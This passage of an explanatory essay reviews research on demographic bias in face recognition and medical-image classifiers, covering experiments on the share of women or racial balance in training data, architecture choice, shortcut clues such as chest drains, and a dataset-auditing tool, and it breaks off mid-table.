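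The government also asked the police inspectorate to find out whether the bias had affected anybody, according to an official answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police*. In a report published in November 2026, inspectors found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which draws on the Guardian's coverage. Some investigators did not know that a match is only a lead they must check before acting, and in a small number of cases officers relied too heavily on matches. Users had also uploaded blurred pictures and pictures with several faces, which make a reliable match less likely regardless of which faces the algorithm learned from.

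## Face recognition retrained on balanced data and with other architectures

Researchers who train their own networks can change one factor, such as the architecture or the share of women in the training photographs, and keep the rest the same. Outsiders who test finished products cannot do this.

### Changing the share of women

Albiero, Zhang and Bowyer (2020), in *How Does Gender Balance In Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?*, trained ResNet-50, a common 50-layer image network, 42 times. They built seven training sets from each of two collections of web photographs, VGGFace2 and the larger MS1MV2. One set was the whole collection, which had more men than women, and another left out enough men to make the numbers equal. The other five were half the size of that balanced set and contained 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% women, with the same number of people and photographs in each.

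The researchers trained networks on every set with three loss functions. With softmax loss, the network must identify which of the thousands of people in the training set a photograph shows. Combined margin loss uses the same task but also penalises correct answers that score only slightly higher than the alternatives. Triplet loss uses three photographs, two of one person and one of somebody else, and penalises the network unless it produces clearly more similar lists of numbers for the two photographs of the same person than for photographs of different people.

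The table gives results for the White people in MORPH, a test collection of mugshot-style pictures. Each figure is the share of same-person pairs that the network correctly matched when the threshold was set so that it wrongly matched 1 in 100,000 pairs of different people.

| Women in the training set | Men (softmax, VGGFace2) | Women (softmax, VGGFace2) | Men (combined margin, MS1MV2) | Women (combined margin, MS1MV2) |
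|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 56.51% | 80.10% | 90.91% | 97.71% |
| 75% | 85.00% | 80.24% | 98.59% | 97.57% |
| 50% | 86.61% | 81.66% | 99.24% | 97.45% |
| 25% | 89.55% | 68.65% | 99.21% | 96.51% |
| 0% | 89.95% | 55.24% | 99.50% | 94.94% |

With softmax loss on VGGFace2, a network trained only on women is 24 points better at recognising women than men, and one trained only on men is 35 points better at recognising men than women. Almost the only difference between these runs was the sex of the people in the training photographs, although the men in the collections were somewhat older than the women. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that leaving people out of the training data can cause a performance gap.

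When the training data was half men and half women, the network was still more accurate for men, recognising 86.61% of their pairs and 81.66% of the women's. Albiero and colleagues made 24 such comparisons across loss functions, training collections and test sets, and accuracy was higher for men in 22 of them.

Most of the gain in accuracy on a group came from the first photographs of that group. Replacing a quarter of the women in an all-female training set with men raised accuracy on men by 28 points, and replacing the rest added only another 5. Accuracy on women was slightly higher when they made up half the set than when they made up all of it, so photographs of men evidently helped the network recognize women, as the formula of Rolf and colleagues allows. Men benefited from mixed training sets less often. They did best with an all-male set in 20 of 24 cases, while women did best with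 an all-female set in only 6.

The most accurate combination was combined margin loss with MS1MV2. On all four test sets, its gap was smallest when 75% of the training data was women. In the paper's abstract, the set with the smallest gap has more men, but the paper's tables show the opposite. A developer could in principle tune the ratio until the gap closes, but the right ratio would not be half and half, and using it would usually reduce accuracy slightly. Each of the 42 combinations was run only once, so differences of a point or less could be chance.

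The loss function also changed the gap between men and women. After training on equal halves of MS1MV2, the network missed a higher percentage of women's pairs than men's, by 9.1 points with triplet loss, 5.8 with softmax and 1.8 with combined margin loss. The gap shrank because the network made far fewer mistakes on everybody, but women's share of the mistakes grew. With triplet loss it missed 13.2% of men's pairs and 22.3% of women's, or 1.7 times as many. With combined margin loss it missed 0.76% and 2.55%, or 3.4 times as many.

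Whether balancing helped also depended on the loss function. With softmax loss, removing men's photographs to equalise the numbers improved accuracy for both sexes in every test. With combined margin loss, the larger, male-dominated set gave better accuracy for both sexes in six of eight tests. Training a separate network for each sex improved accuracy with softmax loss but reduced it by up to 7 points with triplet loss.

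In one failure unrelated to balance, a network trained on VGGFace2 with combined margin loss recognised almost no one in IJB-B, a test set of celebrity pictures of very uneven quality. The training set included enough people, since training on the same number from MS1MV2 gave recognition rates of 41.87% for men and 20.58% for women. Albiero and colleagues suspect that VGGFace2 contains many mislabelled photographs, and that a loss function that enforces clear margins between people is more affected by such errors.

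### Hair, beards and face shape

Hairstyle is the best-supported explanation for part of the accuracy gap between men and women that remains after training on equal numbers of each. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023), a review of work at the University of Notre Dame and the Florida Institute of Technology, describes a 2021 experiment that Albiero also led. The researchers used software to mark which parts of each picture showed the face. In most MORPH pictures of women, the face filled 25% to 45% of the image, compared with 45% to 70% for men, partly because women's hair more often covered the ears and the sides of the face.

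To make the visible area equal, they then blanked out everything outside the region where women's faces usually appear and matched each picture of a woman with a picture of a man that showed nearly the same parts of the face. They did not retrain the network, which had learned from the mostly male MS1MV2. Among Black and White people, women's miss rate fell to men's or slightly below. Among Asian people, the gap narrowed but did not close.

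This is good evidence that a shortage of women in the training data is not needed to explain the misses. But the researchers equalised the pictures largely by hiding parts of men's faces, so the result doesn't show how well the network would do on women with their hair tied back. Hair also does not explain the more dangerous error, the false match. Women's false match rate stayed higher than men's even after the visible areas were equalised.

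Other explanations for false matches have less support. Men's faces vary more in length than women's, which might make them easier to tell apart. The review reports tests on 3D scans of 583 women and 480 men. When researchers selected subsets with nearly the same variation in length, or with the same ratio of width to length, the gap in similarity scores between men and women barely changed. An earlier study by the Notre Dame group controlled for make-up, pose, expression and hair over the forehead, and the network still told individual men apart better than individual women.

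Skin tone is also a weak explanation on its own. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* describes work by Krishnapriya and others on pictures of African American men. They compared pairs of different men whom a network nearly mistook for the same person with pairs that had ordinary similarity scores, and asked observers to rate the skin tone in each picture. Dark skin was hardly more common among the nearly mistaken pairs. A higher false match rate for Black people as a group must then come largely from something else that varies with race, at least among men in well-lit pictures. The study did not include women, for whom *Gender Shades* found the largest errors in a different task, classifying gender.

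The most tightly controlled of these experiments varied men's facial hair in the training data. Ozturk, Wu and Bowyer (2024), in *Can the accuracy bias by facial hairstyle be reduced*, searched a collection of 42 million photographs for men who appeared both clean-shaven and with facial hair, and found 5,000 with at least 12 pictures of each kind. Every training set contained 12 pictures of each of these men, plus the same 60,000 pictures of women. Because only the facial hair changed between sets, this is a much better control than comparing different people. They repeated each training run five times.

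Ozturk and colleagues measured how well a network separates same-person pairs from pairs of strangers with a quantity called d-prime:

d′ = (average score of same-person pairs − average score of strangers) / typical spread of the scores

A higher d′ means fewer errors. The table gives d′ for White men.

| Training pictures of men | Both pictures clean-shaven | One with facial hair | Both with facial hair |
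|---|---|---|---|
| All clean-shaven | 5.35 | 4.76 | 5.36 |
| Half and half | 5.34 | 5.00 | 5.65 |
| All with facial hair | 5.16 | 4.52 | 5.50 |

A balanced training set gave the best results for pairs with facial hair and barely worsened results for clean-shaven pairs. But the gap between the easiest and the hardest pairs was 0.65, slightly more than the 0.60 after training on clean-shaven faces only. A man who has grown a beard between two photographs is harder to recognise, and neither changing the mixture of training pictures nor using many more of them removed that difficulty. Going from 120,000 to 12 million pictures raised d′ for every kind of pair but widened the differences between them.

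Facial hair can reverse a comparison between races. With a network trained on 12 million pictures, Ozturk and colleagues found better separation for White men than for Black men when both pictures showed clean-shaven faces, and the opposite when one or both showed facial hair. Two testers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about racial bias in the same network because their test sets contained different numbers of bearded men.

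### Equal numbers by race

Researchers have run similar tests with race. Many use BUPT-BalancedFace, a training collection of about 1.3 million photographs of 28,000 people, divided equally between groups labelled Caucasian, African, Asian and Indian. In *DenseFace*, Bultygov, Seliutin and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-50 on it and tested the network on a separate collection, RFW, comparing every picture with every other picture of the same racial group. That gave about 50 million pairs of strangers per group. They set one threshold for all groups, at which the network falsely matched 1 in 1,000 pairs of Caucasian strangers.

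At that threshold the false match rate was 0.00615 for African faces, six times the Caucasian rate of 0.001, even though the training data was balanced. The next table compares this network with one that has the same architecture and loss function but was trained on Glint360K, a large unbalanced dataset. It also includes DenseFace, the matching rule the paper proposes. The figures are false matches per 1,000 pairs of strangers, so the Caucasian rate is 1 in every row.

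| Training data | Matching rule | African | Asian | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbalanced | Ordinary | 8.82 | 7.69 | 5.96 |
| Balanced | Ordinary | 6.15 | 1.66 | 4.01 |
| Unbalanced | DenseFace | 0.91 | 0.43 | 0.62 |
| Balanced | DenseFace | 1.43 | 0.88 | 1.03 |

The network trained on balanced data had a much lower false match rate on Asian faces and only a moderately lower one on African faces. Balance may not account for all of the improvement, because the two collections also differ in size and in their photographs. Still, the Asian result fits NIST's finding that some algorithms from Chinese developers lacked the usual gap on East Asian faces. The African result shows that balanced data can leave most of a gap in place.

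DenseFace keeps the trained network unchanged and changes how the system compares the lists of numbers for two faces. The usual method uses only their similarity, but where a network crowds the lists for different people close together, the same similarity is weaker evidence of a match. DenseFace estimates the crowding around each face from a reference set of 54,000 people. It finds the 128 reference faces most similar to the new face and averages their lists of numbers, each of which works like an arrow of length one. Arrows that point in different directions partly cancel, so the average is longer where the faces are more crowded. The arrows are so spread out that Bultygov and colleagues first have to shrink the angles between them artificially, or every region would look equally empty. DenseFace then requires more similarity in crowded regions before it declares a match.

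This cut the false match rate for African faces from 0.00615 to 0.00143 on the network trained on balanced faces. It did not make recognition worse; on the strongest network in the study, the share of same-person pairs recognised at a fixed false match rate stayed at 99.59%.

I don't think the success of DenseFace shows whether the matching rule or the data was the problem. DenseFace's rule compensates for crowding but does not explain why the network crowded some faces together. Training data with equal numbers of people from each group can still differ in the variety of people, lighting or image quality. The remedy also depends partly on balanced data, because most of the gap remained when the researchers used a reference set that was not balanced by race and sex.

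The near-equal rates also depend on how many neighbours the rule uses. With 10 instead of 128, the rule overcorrected and lowered the African rate on the unbalanced network to 0.03 per 1,000. With 1,024, the rate was 4.89. The researchers compared these settings on RFW, the same test set as in the table, so the table may make the method look better than it is. But with the chosen setting, DenseFace also reduced the gaps on a second test set, where the Asian rate for one network fell from 5.16 to 2.38.

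Balancing had more mixed results in another comparison. Linghu, Mohammad and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning*, trained the same 50-layer network on BUPT-BalancedFace and on BUPT-GlobalFace, a larger, unbalanced related dataset. They measured inequality between groups with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every group has the same error rate and 1 if a single group has all the errors.

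Inequality in misses was lower after *unbalanced* training than after balanced training, at 0.06 against 0.13 on RFW and 0.13 against 0.20 on another test set, BFW. Inequality in false matches was 0.64 for both networks on RFW, but on BFW it was much lower after balanced training, at 0.44 against 0.82.

The figures for false matches are less reliable than those for misses. On RFW, the reported values change in steps of about 0.06, as expected if the calculation used about 11 false matches across four groups. A single pair of lookalikes would then shift the result. Comparing all possible pairs, as Bultygov and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

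### Balanced synthetic faces

Balanced collections of real photographs are hard to assemble, and the people in them have often not consented, so some researchers generate faces instead. In *SynthFaces*, Karpukhin, Bobkov and colleagues (2026) trained a generator on the lists of numbers that a recognition network computes for about 50,000 real faces. They used it to produce new lists spread evenly over age, race and sex, and turned these into 500,000 pictures of 10,000 invented people. They then trained a recognition network on the pictures and compared it with networks trained on two other synthetic collections, HyperFace and Vec2Face.

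The researchers measured fairness by dividing each racial group's miss rate by the overall miss rate and taking the highest ratio, so a score of 1 means all groups have the same miss rate. They did this at a false match rate of 0.1% and averaged the result over five standard tests.

| Synthetic training data | Highest group miss rate relative to overall | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SynthFaces | 1.10 | 76.4% |
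| HyperFace | 1.28 | 88.4% |
| Vec2Face | 1.53 | 93.5% |

Training on the balanced faces gave the most equal miss rates across groups but by far the worst accuracy, on tests where guessing would score about 50%. The low accuracy makes the fairness figure less impressive, because a recogniser that misses enough same-person pairs will score as fair whatever data it learned from. If it misses 90% of these pairs overall, the ratio of the worst-off group's miss rate to the overall rate can't exceed 1.11, because no group can miss more than 100%.

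The comparison also did not isolate the effect of the data. For instance, the SynthFaces network had 100 layers, while the Vec2Face network had 50. Karpukhin and colleagues suggest in one place that balanced data may lower scores on the standard tests, where most faces are White, and in another that their network was at an earlier stage of training.

Their generator also showed representation bias. For combinations of age and race that were rare among its 50,000 real faces, it tended to produce people who looked too much alike. The researchers removed many of the lookalikes, which made the age mix less even. A generator can produce any number of faces with a given label, but it has trouble producing variety that was missing from its training data.

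### Changing the architecture

In *Rethinking Bias Mitigation*, Dooley, Dickerson and colleagues (2022) kept the data fixed, with equal numbers of men and women, and changed the model instead. They trained 29 architectures in 355 runs on subsets of VGGFace2 and of CelebA, a collection of celebrity pictures. The architectures ranged from ResNets to vision transformers, a newer design that cuts a picture into patches and relates them to each other. For each architecture, they also varied the loss function, the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the network's numbers) and the size of the optimiser's steps.

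Their main measure of bias is rank disparity. Take one photograph and sort all the others by how similar the network considers them. The photograph's rank is the number of pictures of other people that come before the first picture of the same person. A rank of 0 means that the network got it right, and a rank of 7 means that seven pictures of strangers looked more similar. Rank disparity compares the averages for men and women:

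rank disparity = | average rank of men's photographs − average rank of women's photographs |

If men's photographs have an average rank of 1 and women's an average rank of 3, the disparity is 2. The disparity is an absolute value, so readers can't tell from it which sex did worse. It is also sensitive to a few very bad cases. Ranks tend to grow with the number of pictures in the test, so values from different datasets are not comparable.

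Overall error predicted rank disparity poorly. Among networks with error below 30%, the correlation between the two was 0.11 on CelebA and 0.29 on VGGFace2, where 1 would mean they rise and fall together exactly. A developer who picks the most accurate network may therefore miss one that is nearly as accurate and treats men and women more equally. The number of adjustable values in a network was not significantly related to its disparity either.

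Dooley and colleagues then searched for better designs automatically. They started from the Dual Path Network (DPN), the architecture with the lowest error on both datasets. Its repeating block contains three operations, and they allowed nine options for each, giving 729 possible architectures. A search program trained some of these and used the results to pick which to try next, to find designs with both low error and low rank disparity. It could also change the loss function, optimiser and step size.

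On VGGFace2, the best design from the paper's search had a rank disparity of 0.23, compared with 0.27 for the conventional networks DPN and ReXNet and 0.38 for the vision transformer Swin. Two other search methods found designs with 0.41 and 0.60. On CelebA, the best new design had a disparity of 1.96, compared with 4.6 for a standard baseline. The gain in accuracy is harder to measure because the paper gives two error rates for some of the older networks: 3.56% and 3.98% for DPN on VGGFace2, and 11.30% and 4.35% for the CelebA baseline. The new VGGFace2 design had an error rate of 3.66%, which is between the two figures for DPN.

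The researchers also tried adding older methods of reducing bias to the new designs. One method deliberately mislabels some training pictures of the group that the network recognises better. It cut the rank disparity of one CelebA design from 2.18 to 0.03, a figure the researchers highlight, but raised its error from 3.25% to 5.20%. On the other two new CelebA designs, it more than doubled the disparity and pushed the error above 12%, so I would not rely much on the 0.03 result.

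### Whether bias is inherent to an architecture

Dooley and colleagues conclude that biases are "inherent to neural network architectures themselves". In their runs, the gap changed with the architecture while the data stayed the same, so model design does affect the size of the gap. This does not establish that the gap originates in the architecture. Suppose three architectures trained on the same photographs have gaps of 4, 5 and 6 points. The choice of architecture explains the two-point spread, but the four points common to all three could still come from the photographs.

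Data with equal numbers of men and women can still be skewed. The work on hair and beards shows how much pictures can differ between groups of the same size, and every architecture in the study used the same pictures. The 355 runs show that architectures respond differently to the same data. This is a weaker claim than that architectures are inherently biased, but it may be just as useful to a developer choosing between two networks.

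An earlier experiment cited by Dooley and colleagues supports the strong claim better. In it, untrained networks with random weights already had gaps much like those of trained networks. Training data cannot cause a gap in an untrained network, but the test photographs can. If a woman's hair covers half her face in one picture and not in the next, almost any network, trained or not, will represent the two pictures differently.

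The best architectures on VGGFace2 and CelebA overlapped only partly. If bias were a fixed property of an architecture, the same ones should come out best on every dataset. On VGGFace2, versions of DPN and ReXNet offered the best trade-offs between error and disparity among conventional networks. On CelebA, these two were again among the best, but so were three other families. Some of the differences may be chance, because a few architectures gave very different results when the researchers retrained them from new random starting points.

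The new designs also did well on tests of race and age, although the researchers had considered only sex in their search. On a test of age groups, the VGGFace2 design had a disparity of 18.8, against 21.1 to 28.9 for the older networks. This makes it less likely that the search exploited a quirk of one test. But the researchers used networks already trained on VGGFace2 or CelebA and did not retrain the architectures on other data. For that reason, and because the search had also chosen the loss function and optimiser, the result cannot be credited to the architecture alone.

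A fairer test would train several architectures on several mixtures of faces and see whether the gap follows the architecture, the mixture or particular combinations of the two. Linghu and colleagues did a small part of this by training 50-layer and 100-layer versions of the same kind of network on the same balanced faces, with the same loss function. The deeper network recognised more people but spread its misses slightly less evenly on all three test sets. On RFW, inequality in misses rose from 0.135 to 0.157. By an older measure, which gives each racial group its own threshold, the deeper network looked fairer. Switching the 50-layer network from balanced to unbalanced data changed the RFW figure about three times as much, lowering it from 0.135 to 0.064, though the unbalanced collection was also larger, which may explain part of the change.

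## Medical images with too few women or too little dark skin

Software that reads medical images can have the same defect as face recognition software, but its errors are missed diagnoses and false alarms. Two large public collections of chest X-rays record each patient's sex, so researchers can choose how many women's X-rays to train a model on.

### Chest X-rays with different shares of women

In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) trained networks to recognise 14 chest conditions. They used a US National Institutes of Health (NIH) collection of 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients, in which 56.5% of the images were of men. The training sets contained 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% women. The researchers repeated the experiment on 20 random splits of the collection, each with 48,568 images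 and equal numbers of male and female cases of each condition. They also checked the results on a second collection, CheXpert, with 27,147 images per split, and with the DenseNet, ResNet and Inception-v3 architectures.

They measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random image with the disease than to a random image without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. AUC doesn't depend on a cut-off, so a badly chosen cut-off can't explain a difference in AUC.

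Networks trained only on men had a lower AUC for women than networks trained only on women, and the reverse held for men. This happened with all three architectures and in both collections. When one sex supplied only 25% of the images, the average AUC for that sex was significantly lower than after training on equal halves. But replacing half of the images in a single-sex training set with images of the other sex did not significantly change the AUC for the original sex, as one would expect from the formula for error and sample size if the two sexes' X-rays have much in common.

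This design supports a causal claim that an audit like *Gender Shades* cannot, because Larrazabal and colleagues kept the network, the number of images and the number of ill patients the same and changed only the patients' sex. A single selection of patients could mislead by chance, but 20 selections are very unlikely to. Their result shows that leaving women out made the networks worse for women. It doesn't show which features of women's X-rays the networks needed, because men and women also differ in other ways, including how doctors had treated them. Nor does it show that unequal numbers cause the whole gap.

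### Breast shadows

Some gaps remained regardless of the mix of patients. Anatomy is a plausible cause, because breast tissue leaves the lung behind it underexposed. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) notes that breast shadows can hide a lung opacity even from radiologists. If shadows cause the gaps, adding more X-rays of women to the training data might not help.

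Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues tested this on the same two collections in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias* (2023). They trained a ResNet-50 on data with 0%, 50% or 100% women, using one X-ray per patient because a few patients had dozens. For pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, the network did better on men in the NIH collection, even when trained only on women, but better on women in CheXpert. Women's anatomy presumably does not differ between the collections, so the reversal suggests that breast shadows are not the main cause.

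Weng and colleagues also cropped out the lower two fifths of every image, leaving only the part above the breasts. Accuracy fell slightly for both sexes, and the gap between them remained. Then they trained networks on one collection and tested them on the other. Large gaps for pneumothorax appeared only in tests on NIH images, whichever collection the network was trained on. At least part of the gap therefore came from the test images.

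### Chest drains as a shortcut

Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, a tube that shows up on an X-ray. In both collections, around half of the patients with a collapsed lung already had a drain. A network can therefore lower its average penalty by detecting the tube instead of the collapsed lung. This is an example of shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a clue that goes along with the right answer in the data but is not what it is supposed to detect. The clue may be a piece of equipment, a hospital's mark in the corner of the picture or a sign of the patient's sex. A drain is a particularly useless clue because a patient who has one has already seen a doctor about the lung.

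*Slicing Through Bias* (Olesen, Weng and colleagues, 2024) found that drains were not equally common in men and women. The study used labels that earlier researchers had collected for part of each dataset.

| Patients | Men with a drain | Women with a drain |
|---|---|---|
| NIH, collapsed lung | 49.5% | 42.8% |
| CheXpert, collapsed lung | 50.5% | 50.2% |
| CheXpert, no collapsed lung | 23.0% | 14.7% |

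Suppose a model did nothing but report a collapsed lung whenever it saw a drain. In CheXpert it would find half of the cases in both sexes, but it would raise a false alarm for 23% of the healthy-lunged men and only 15% of the women. The AUC of such a yes-or-no rule is:

AUC = (1 + share of cases found − share of false alarms) / 2

That gives 0.64 for men and 0.68 for women, a four-point gap from a rule that uses no information about the lung. In the NIH collection, the same rule would find more of the men's cases. Relying on drains would therefore favour women in CheXpert and probably men in NIH, the reversal that Weng and colleagues could not explain.

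Real networks presumably use the lung as well, but Olesen and colleagues found that theirs gave higher scores to X-rays with drains in both sexes, whether or not the patient had a collapsed lung. They had trained the networks on equal numbers of men and women. On a CheXpert test set with the usual proportions of drains, the AUC differed significantly between the sexes. When they chose the test X-rays so that drains were equally common in men and women, the difference was no longer significant. Some difference may remain, and the drain labels are not very reliable, since non-experts supplied some of them and two studies of the NIH collection disagree on how common drains are. Still, drains explain the results better than breast shadows do, and the explanation doesn't require any difference between male and female bodies.

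To find this problem, a developer would have had to count drains separately for ill men, ill women, healthy men and healthy women, and neither collection came with drain labels. Counting patients by sex would have shown a perfectly balanced training set, and counting them by diagnosis would not have shown the drains either.

Olesen and colleagues looked for such clues with a program that clusters pictures the network represents similarly and picks out the clusters with the best and worst predictions. People then look for what the pictures in each cluster have in common. For atelectasis, in which part of a lung deflates, the clusters differed in whether heart-monitor cables were visible. Among patients without the condition, 95 of 100 pictures from the worst cluster showed cables, compared with 10 of 100 from the best. Among patients with it, cables appeared in 50% of pictures from the worst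 cluster and 99% from the best. This pattern would be expected if the network treats cables as a sign of disease, but the researchers did not test whether the cables explain the gap between men and women.

If most of the ill people in the training data are men, a model can also gain accuracy by treating signs of a male body as signs of illness, and then it will miss ill women. *Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models* describes an experiment on this with photoacoustic images, which combine laser light and ultrasound. In the most extreme training set, every ill person was a man. Larrazabal and colleagues had prevented this shortcut by giving both sexes the same number of cases.

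### An Alzheimer's model that did better on women

Balancing the numbers of women and men can also leave a gap in women's favour. For *Higher performance for women than men in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease detection* (2023), Klingenberg, Stark and colleagues trained small networks on brain scans from 432 people, 126 of whom had Alzheimer's disease. They dropped people at random until every five-year age band had as many women as men, among both the ill and the healthy. They trained 50 networks, five on each of ten splits of the data.

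| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Ill people recognised | 83.8% | 71.1% |
| Healthy people cleared | 91.4% | 87.0% |
| Average of the two | 87.6% | 79.1% |
| AUC | 0.950 | 0.862 |

The networks missed 29% of the ill men and 16% of the ill women. No single cut-off would have given both sexes equal results. Judging by clinical tests, the men were as ill as the women or slightly more so, which should have made them at least as easy to recognise.

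Klingenberg and colleagues suggest two main reasons. Men seem to tolerate more Alzheimer's damage before they show symptoms, so some of the men labeled healthy may have had brains that looked ill. Chen and colleagues would call this noise, and more scans of the same kind would not remove it. The disease also seems to take more varied forms in men. If so, a dataset with equal numbers of men and women covers men less well, and more scans of men might help.

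The researchers could not tell these apart because they had too few scans to vary the share of men, and accuracy dropped sharply when they tried a training set half the size. The gap is also less certain than the reported significance levels suggest, because each test set contained only 18 people with Alzheimer's, about nine of them men, and the 50 runs reused the same people.

### Skin cancer in men and women

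Results from a skin-cancer detector seem at first to contradict Larrazabal and colleagues. In *Does sex matter?*, Sies, Winkler and colleagues (2022) tested Moleanalyzer Pro, a detector approved for sale, on 773 images from women and 776 from men. The detector found 87.0% of the cancers in women and 87.1% in men, with AUCs of 0.984 and 0.979, even though about 60% of the images in most public collections of this kind came from men.

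The 60% figure describes public collections that developers often use, not the product's own training set, so it does not support people's claim that the network learned mostly from men and was fair anyway. A 60:40 mix is also only mildly skewed. In the X-ray experiment, the lowest share above zero was 25%, and the share hardly mattered between 50% and 100%. A test of this size could also have missed a modest gap, because the margin of error on the share of cancers found was about five percentage points either way.

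In *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026) controlled the share of women in the training data. They started with 71,035 images from the ISIC archive, a public collection of close-ups that doctors take with a dermatoscope, a lighted magnifier. After they removed duplicates, images without an age and repeated images of the same patient, 35,884 remained, of which 7,074 showed cancers. From these they built training sets with 0%, 5%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 95% or 100% women. Each had 3,528 images, half of them showing cancers, with equal numbers of patients under and over 60 for each sex. The test sets had 1,264 images, half from each sex.

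The researchers trained a ResNet-50 in three ways. The ordinary version learned only to tell malignant from benign. The "reinforcing" version also learned to predict the patient's sex, in the hope that a second task would lead it to more general features. The adversarial version was penalized when the patient's sex could be predicted from its internal numbers. They trained each version on five random draws of each mix, for 105 runs in total. Overall AUC stayed between about 0.79 and 0.85 for every method and mix, so the results differed mostly in which patients benefited.

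| Women in the training set | Ordinary network does better on |
|---|---|
| 0%, 5% or 25% | Men |
| 50%, 75% or 95% | Neither |
| 100% | Women, by a smaller margin |

When women made up 5% of the training set, the network did clearly worse on them, but when men made up 5%, or about 180 images, it did as well on men as on women. Raumanns and colleagues conclude that sex gaps arise mainly from imbalance. Their results do show that the mix matters, but if imbalance were the only cause, the network should also have done worse on men when they made up 5%. They suspect that the network relies on male features such as body hair. With five draws per mix and no significance tests, some of the pattern may also be chance.

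The other two methods helped least where the gap was largest. The reinforcing version treated the sexes alike when women made up half or more of the data, but not when men were in the majority, because the data then included too few women for the model to learn equal treatment. After training on 5% women, it classified nearly everyone as male. On a scale where 0 is a perfect prediction of sex and 1 is a confident mistake, it scored 0.001 for men and 0.959 for women. The adversarial version closed the gap when women made up 95% of the data, but it often favoured men in other mixes.

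A second set of 45 runs varied age. The training sets had mostly younger patients, mostly older ones or equal numbers from five age groups, always with equal numbers of men and women. Patients aged 50 or under had the highest AUC whatever the mix, and the groups over 60 were generally below 0.85. However, the ordinary network did better on people aged 71 to 80 when their share of the training set rose from 10% to 20%. Raumanns and colleagues suggest that wrinkles and age spots hide the signs of cancer in older patients. The results for the youngest group may also have been inflated, because its malignant cases clustered near age 50 while its benign ones covered the whole range, so the networks could use older-looking skin as a clue. The amount of data also changed with the mix, with 2,348 images in the mostly older training set and 4,740 in the mostly younger one.

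The researchers also tested all their networks on two other collections without further training. AUC dropped on 1,011 dermatoscope images from Italy and dropped further on 1,179 smartphone photographs from Brazil. The gaps between men and women were much smaller on the Italian images than on the ISIC images, so they are unlikely to come from a fixed difference between male and female skin.

Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness and sex differences in skin cancer detection*, trained models on the Brazilian photographs instead, using five mixes that ranged from 0% to 100% women. The mix made no significant difference, but a ResNet-50 did better on men overall, with an AUC of 0.758 for men and 0.716 for women. A much simpler model, which used ten hand-picked measurements such as asymmetry and colour, did not do better on men (0.727 for men and 0.745 for women). The collection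 is small, and each test set had only 104 patients, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of the mix.

Raumanns and colleagues think dataset size explains why their results differ from those of Sies and colleagues, whose product they say used more than 150,000 images. This is plausible because a larger collection has more women even if their share is low. But the X-ray networks were trained on tens of thousands of images and still did worse on a sex that supplied a quarter of them. Raumanns and colleagues also cite a 2023 study that found significant performance gaps by sex and race in a chest X-ray foundation model, a large, general-purpose network that developers adapt to particular tasks.

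### Dark skin in dermatology collections

Most public collections don't record skin tone, so researchers can't use them to run the same experiment on it. Pedersen and colleagues summarise several surveys. In one, only 7 of 70 studies of skin-disease software gave any information about skin tone for at least one dataset. In another, 9 of 52 articles reported the distribution of skin type or race, and those that did still had too few people with darker skin. A third found 21 open datasets and 17 open atlases of skin images, in which skin type was poorly reported and poorly represented. The ISIC archive has few or no images of darker skin.

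Collections can also be less varied than their size suggests. When researchers removed duplicates and repeated patients from the 2020 ISIC training set, it shrank from 33,126 images to 3,078. The Brazilian photographs include a wider range of skin types, though lighter skin is still the most common. Diverse Dermatology Images, which researchers assembled to address the shortage of dark skin, has fewer than 1,000 images.

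Where skin-type labels exist, they usually follow the Fitzpatrick scale, which *Gender Shades* also used. Dermatologists designed it to describe how white skin reacts to sunlight and added types V and VI later. Types IV and V each cover a much wider range of skin tones than the other types. A dataset could therefore have the same number of images for all six types and still have few examples of some dark shades.

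There is evidence that the shortage does harm. Pedersen and colleagues report that existing models did worse on the darker skin in Diverse Dermatology Images. On another collection, Fitzpatrick-17k, a model was more accurate on skin types similar to those it was trained on. This suggests that adding images of darker skin to the training data would improve results for darker-skinned patients, but the evidence is weaker than the X-ray experiment because diseases and photographs can also differ between skin types.

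The evidence on race in chest X-rays also comes largely from audits. Weng and colleagues describe research in which leading classifiers more often failed to detect disease in women and non-white patients. They also describe replies that age, disease rates and faulty labels could distort such comparisons. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, a review, concludes that the gaps found in different studies can't be pooled on a common scale because the studies measured different things, such as missed disease of any kind or misses of one condition.

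### A tool for finding shortcuts in a dataset

In July 2026, ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* reported that Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, had published a tool that searches a dataset for possible shortcuts before anyone trains a diagnostic model on it. Mathias Unberath, one of its developers, explained why it is needed in The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training*: "we have zero control over what the model uses to make the prediction".

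Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, set out how the tool, G-AUDIT, works. It gives two scores to every recorded property of the images, such as the patient's age or the year of the picture. The first is utility, or how much the property alone reveals about the diagnosis:

utility = uncertainty about the diagnosis − uncertainty that remains once the property is known

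If one hospital sent only images of cancers and another only images of harmless moles, knowing the hospital would remove all uncertainty about the diagnosis. The second score is detectability, which measures how well a network can predict the property from the image. A property is a likely shortcut only if both scores are high, because a model can't use a property it can't detect. The tool can train separate networks on ill and healthy patients so that they can't infer the property from signs of the disease.

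Drenkow and colleagues applied it to the 25,331 training images of the 2019 ISIC dataset, leaving out those with missing information.

| Property | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
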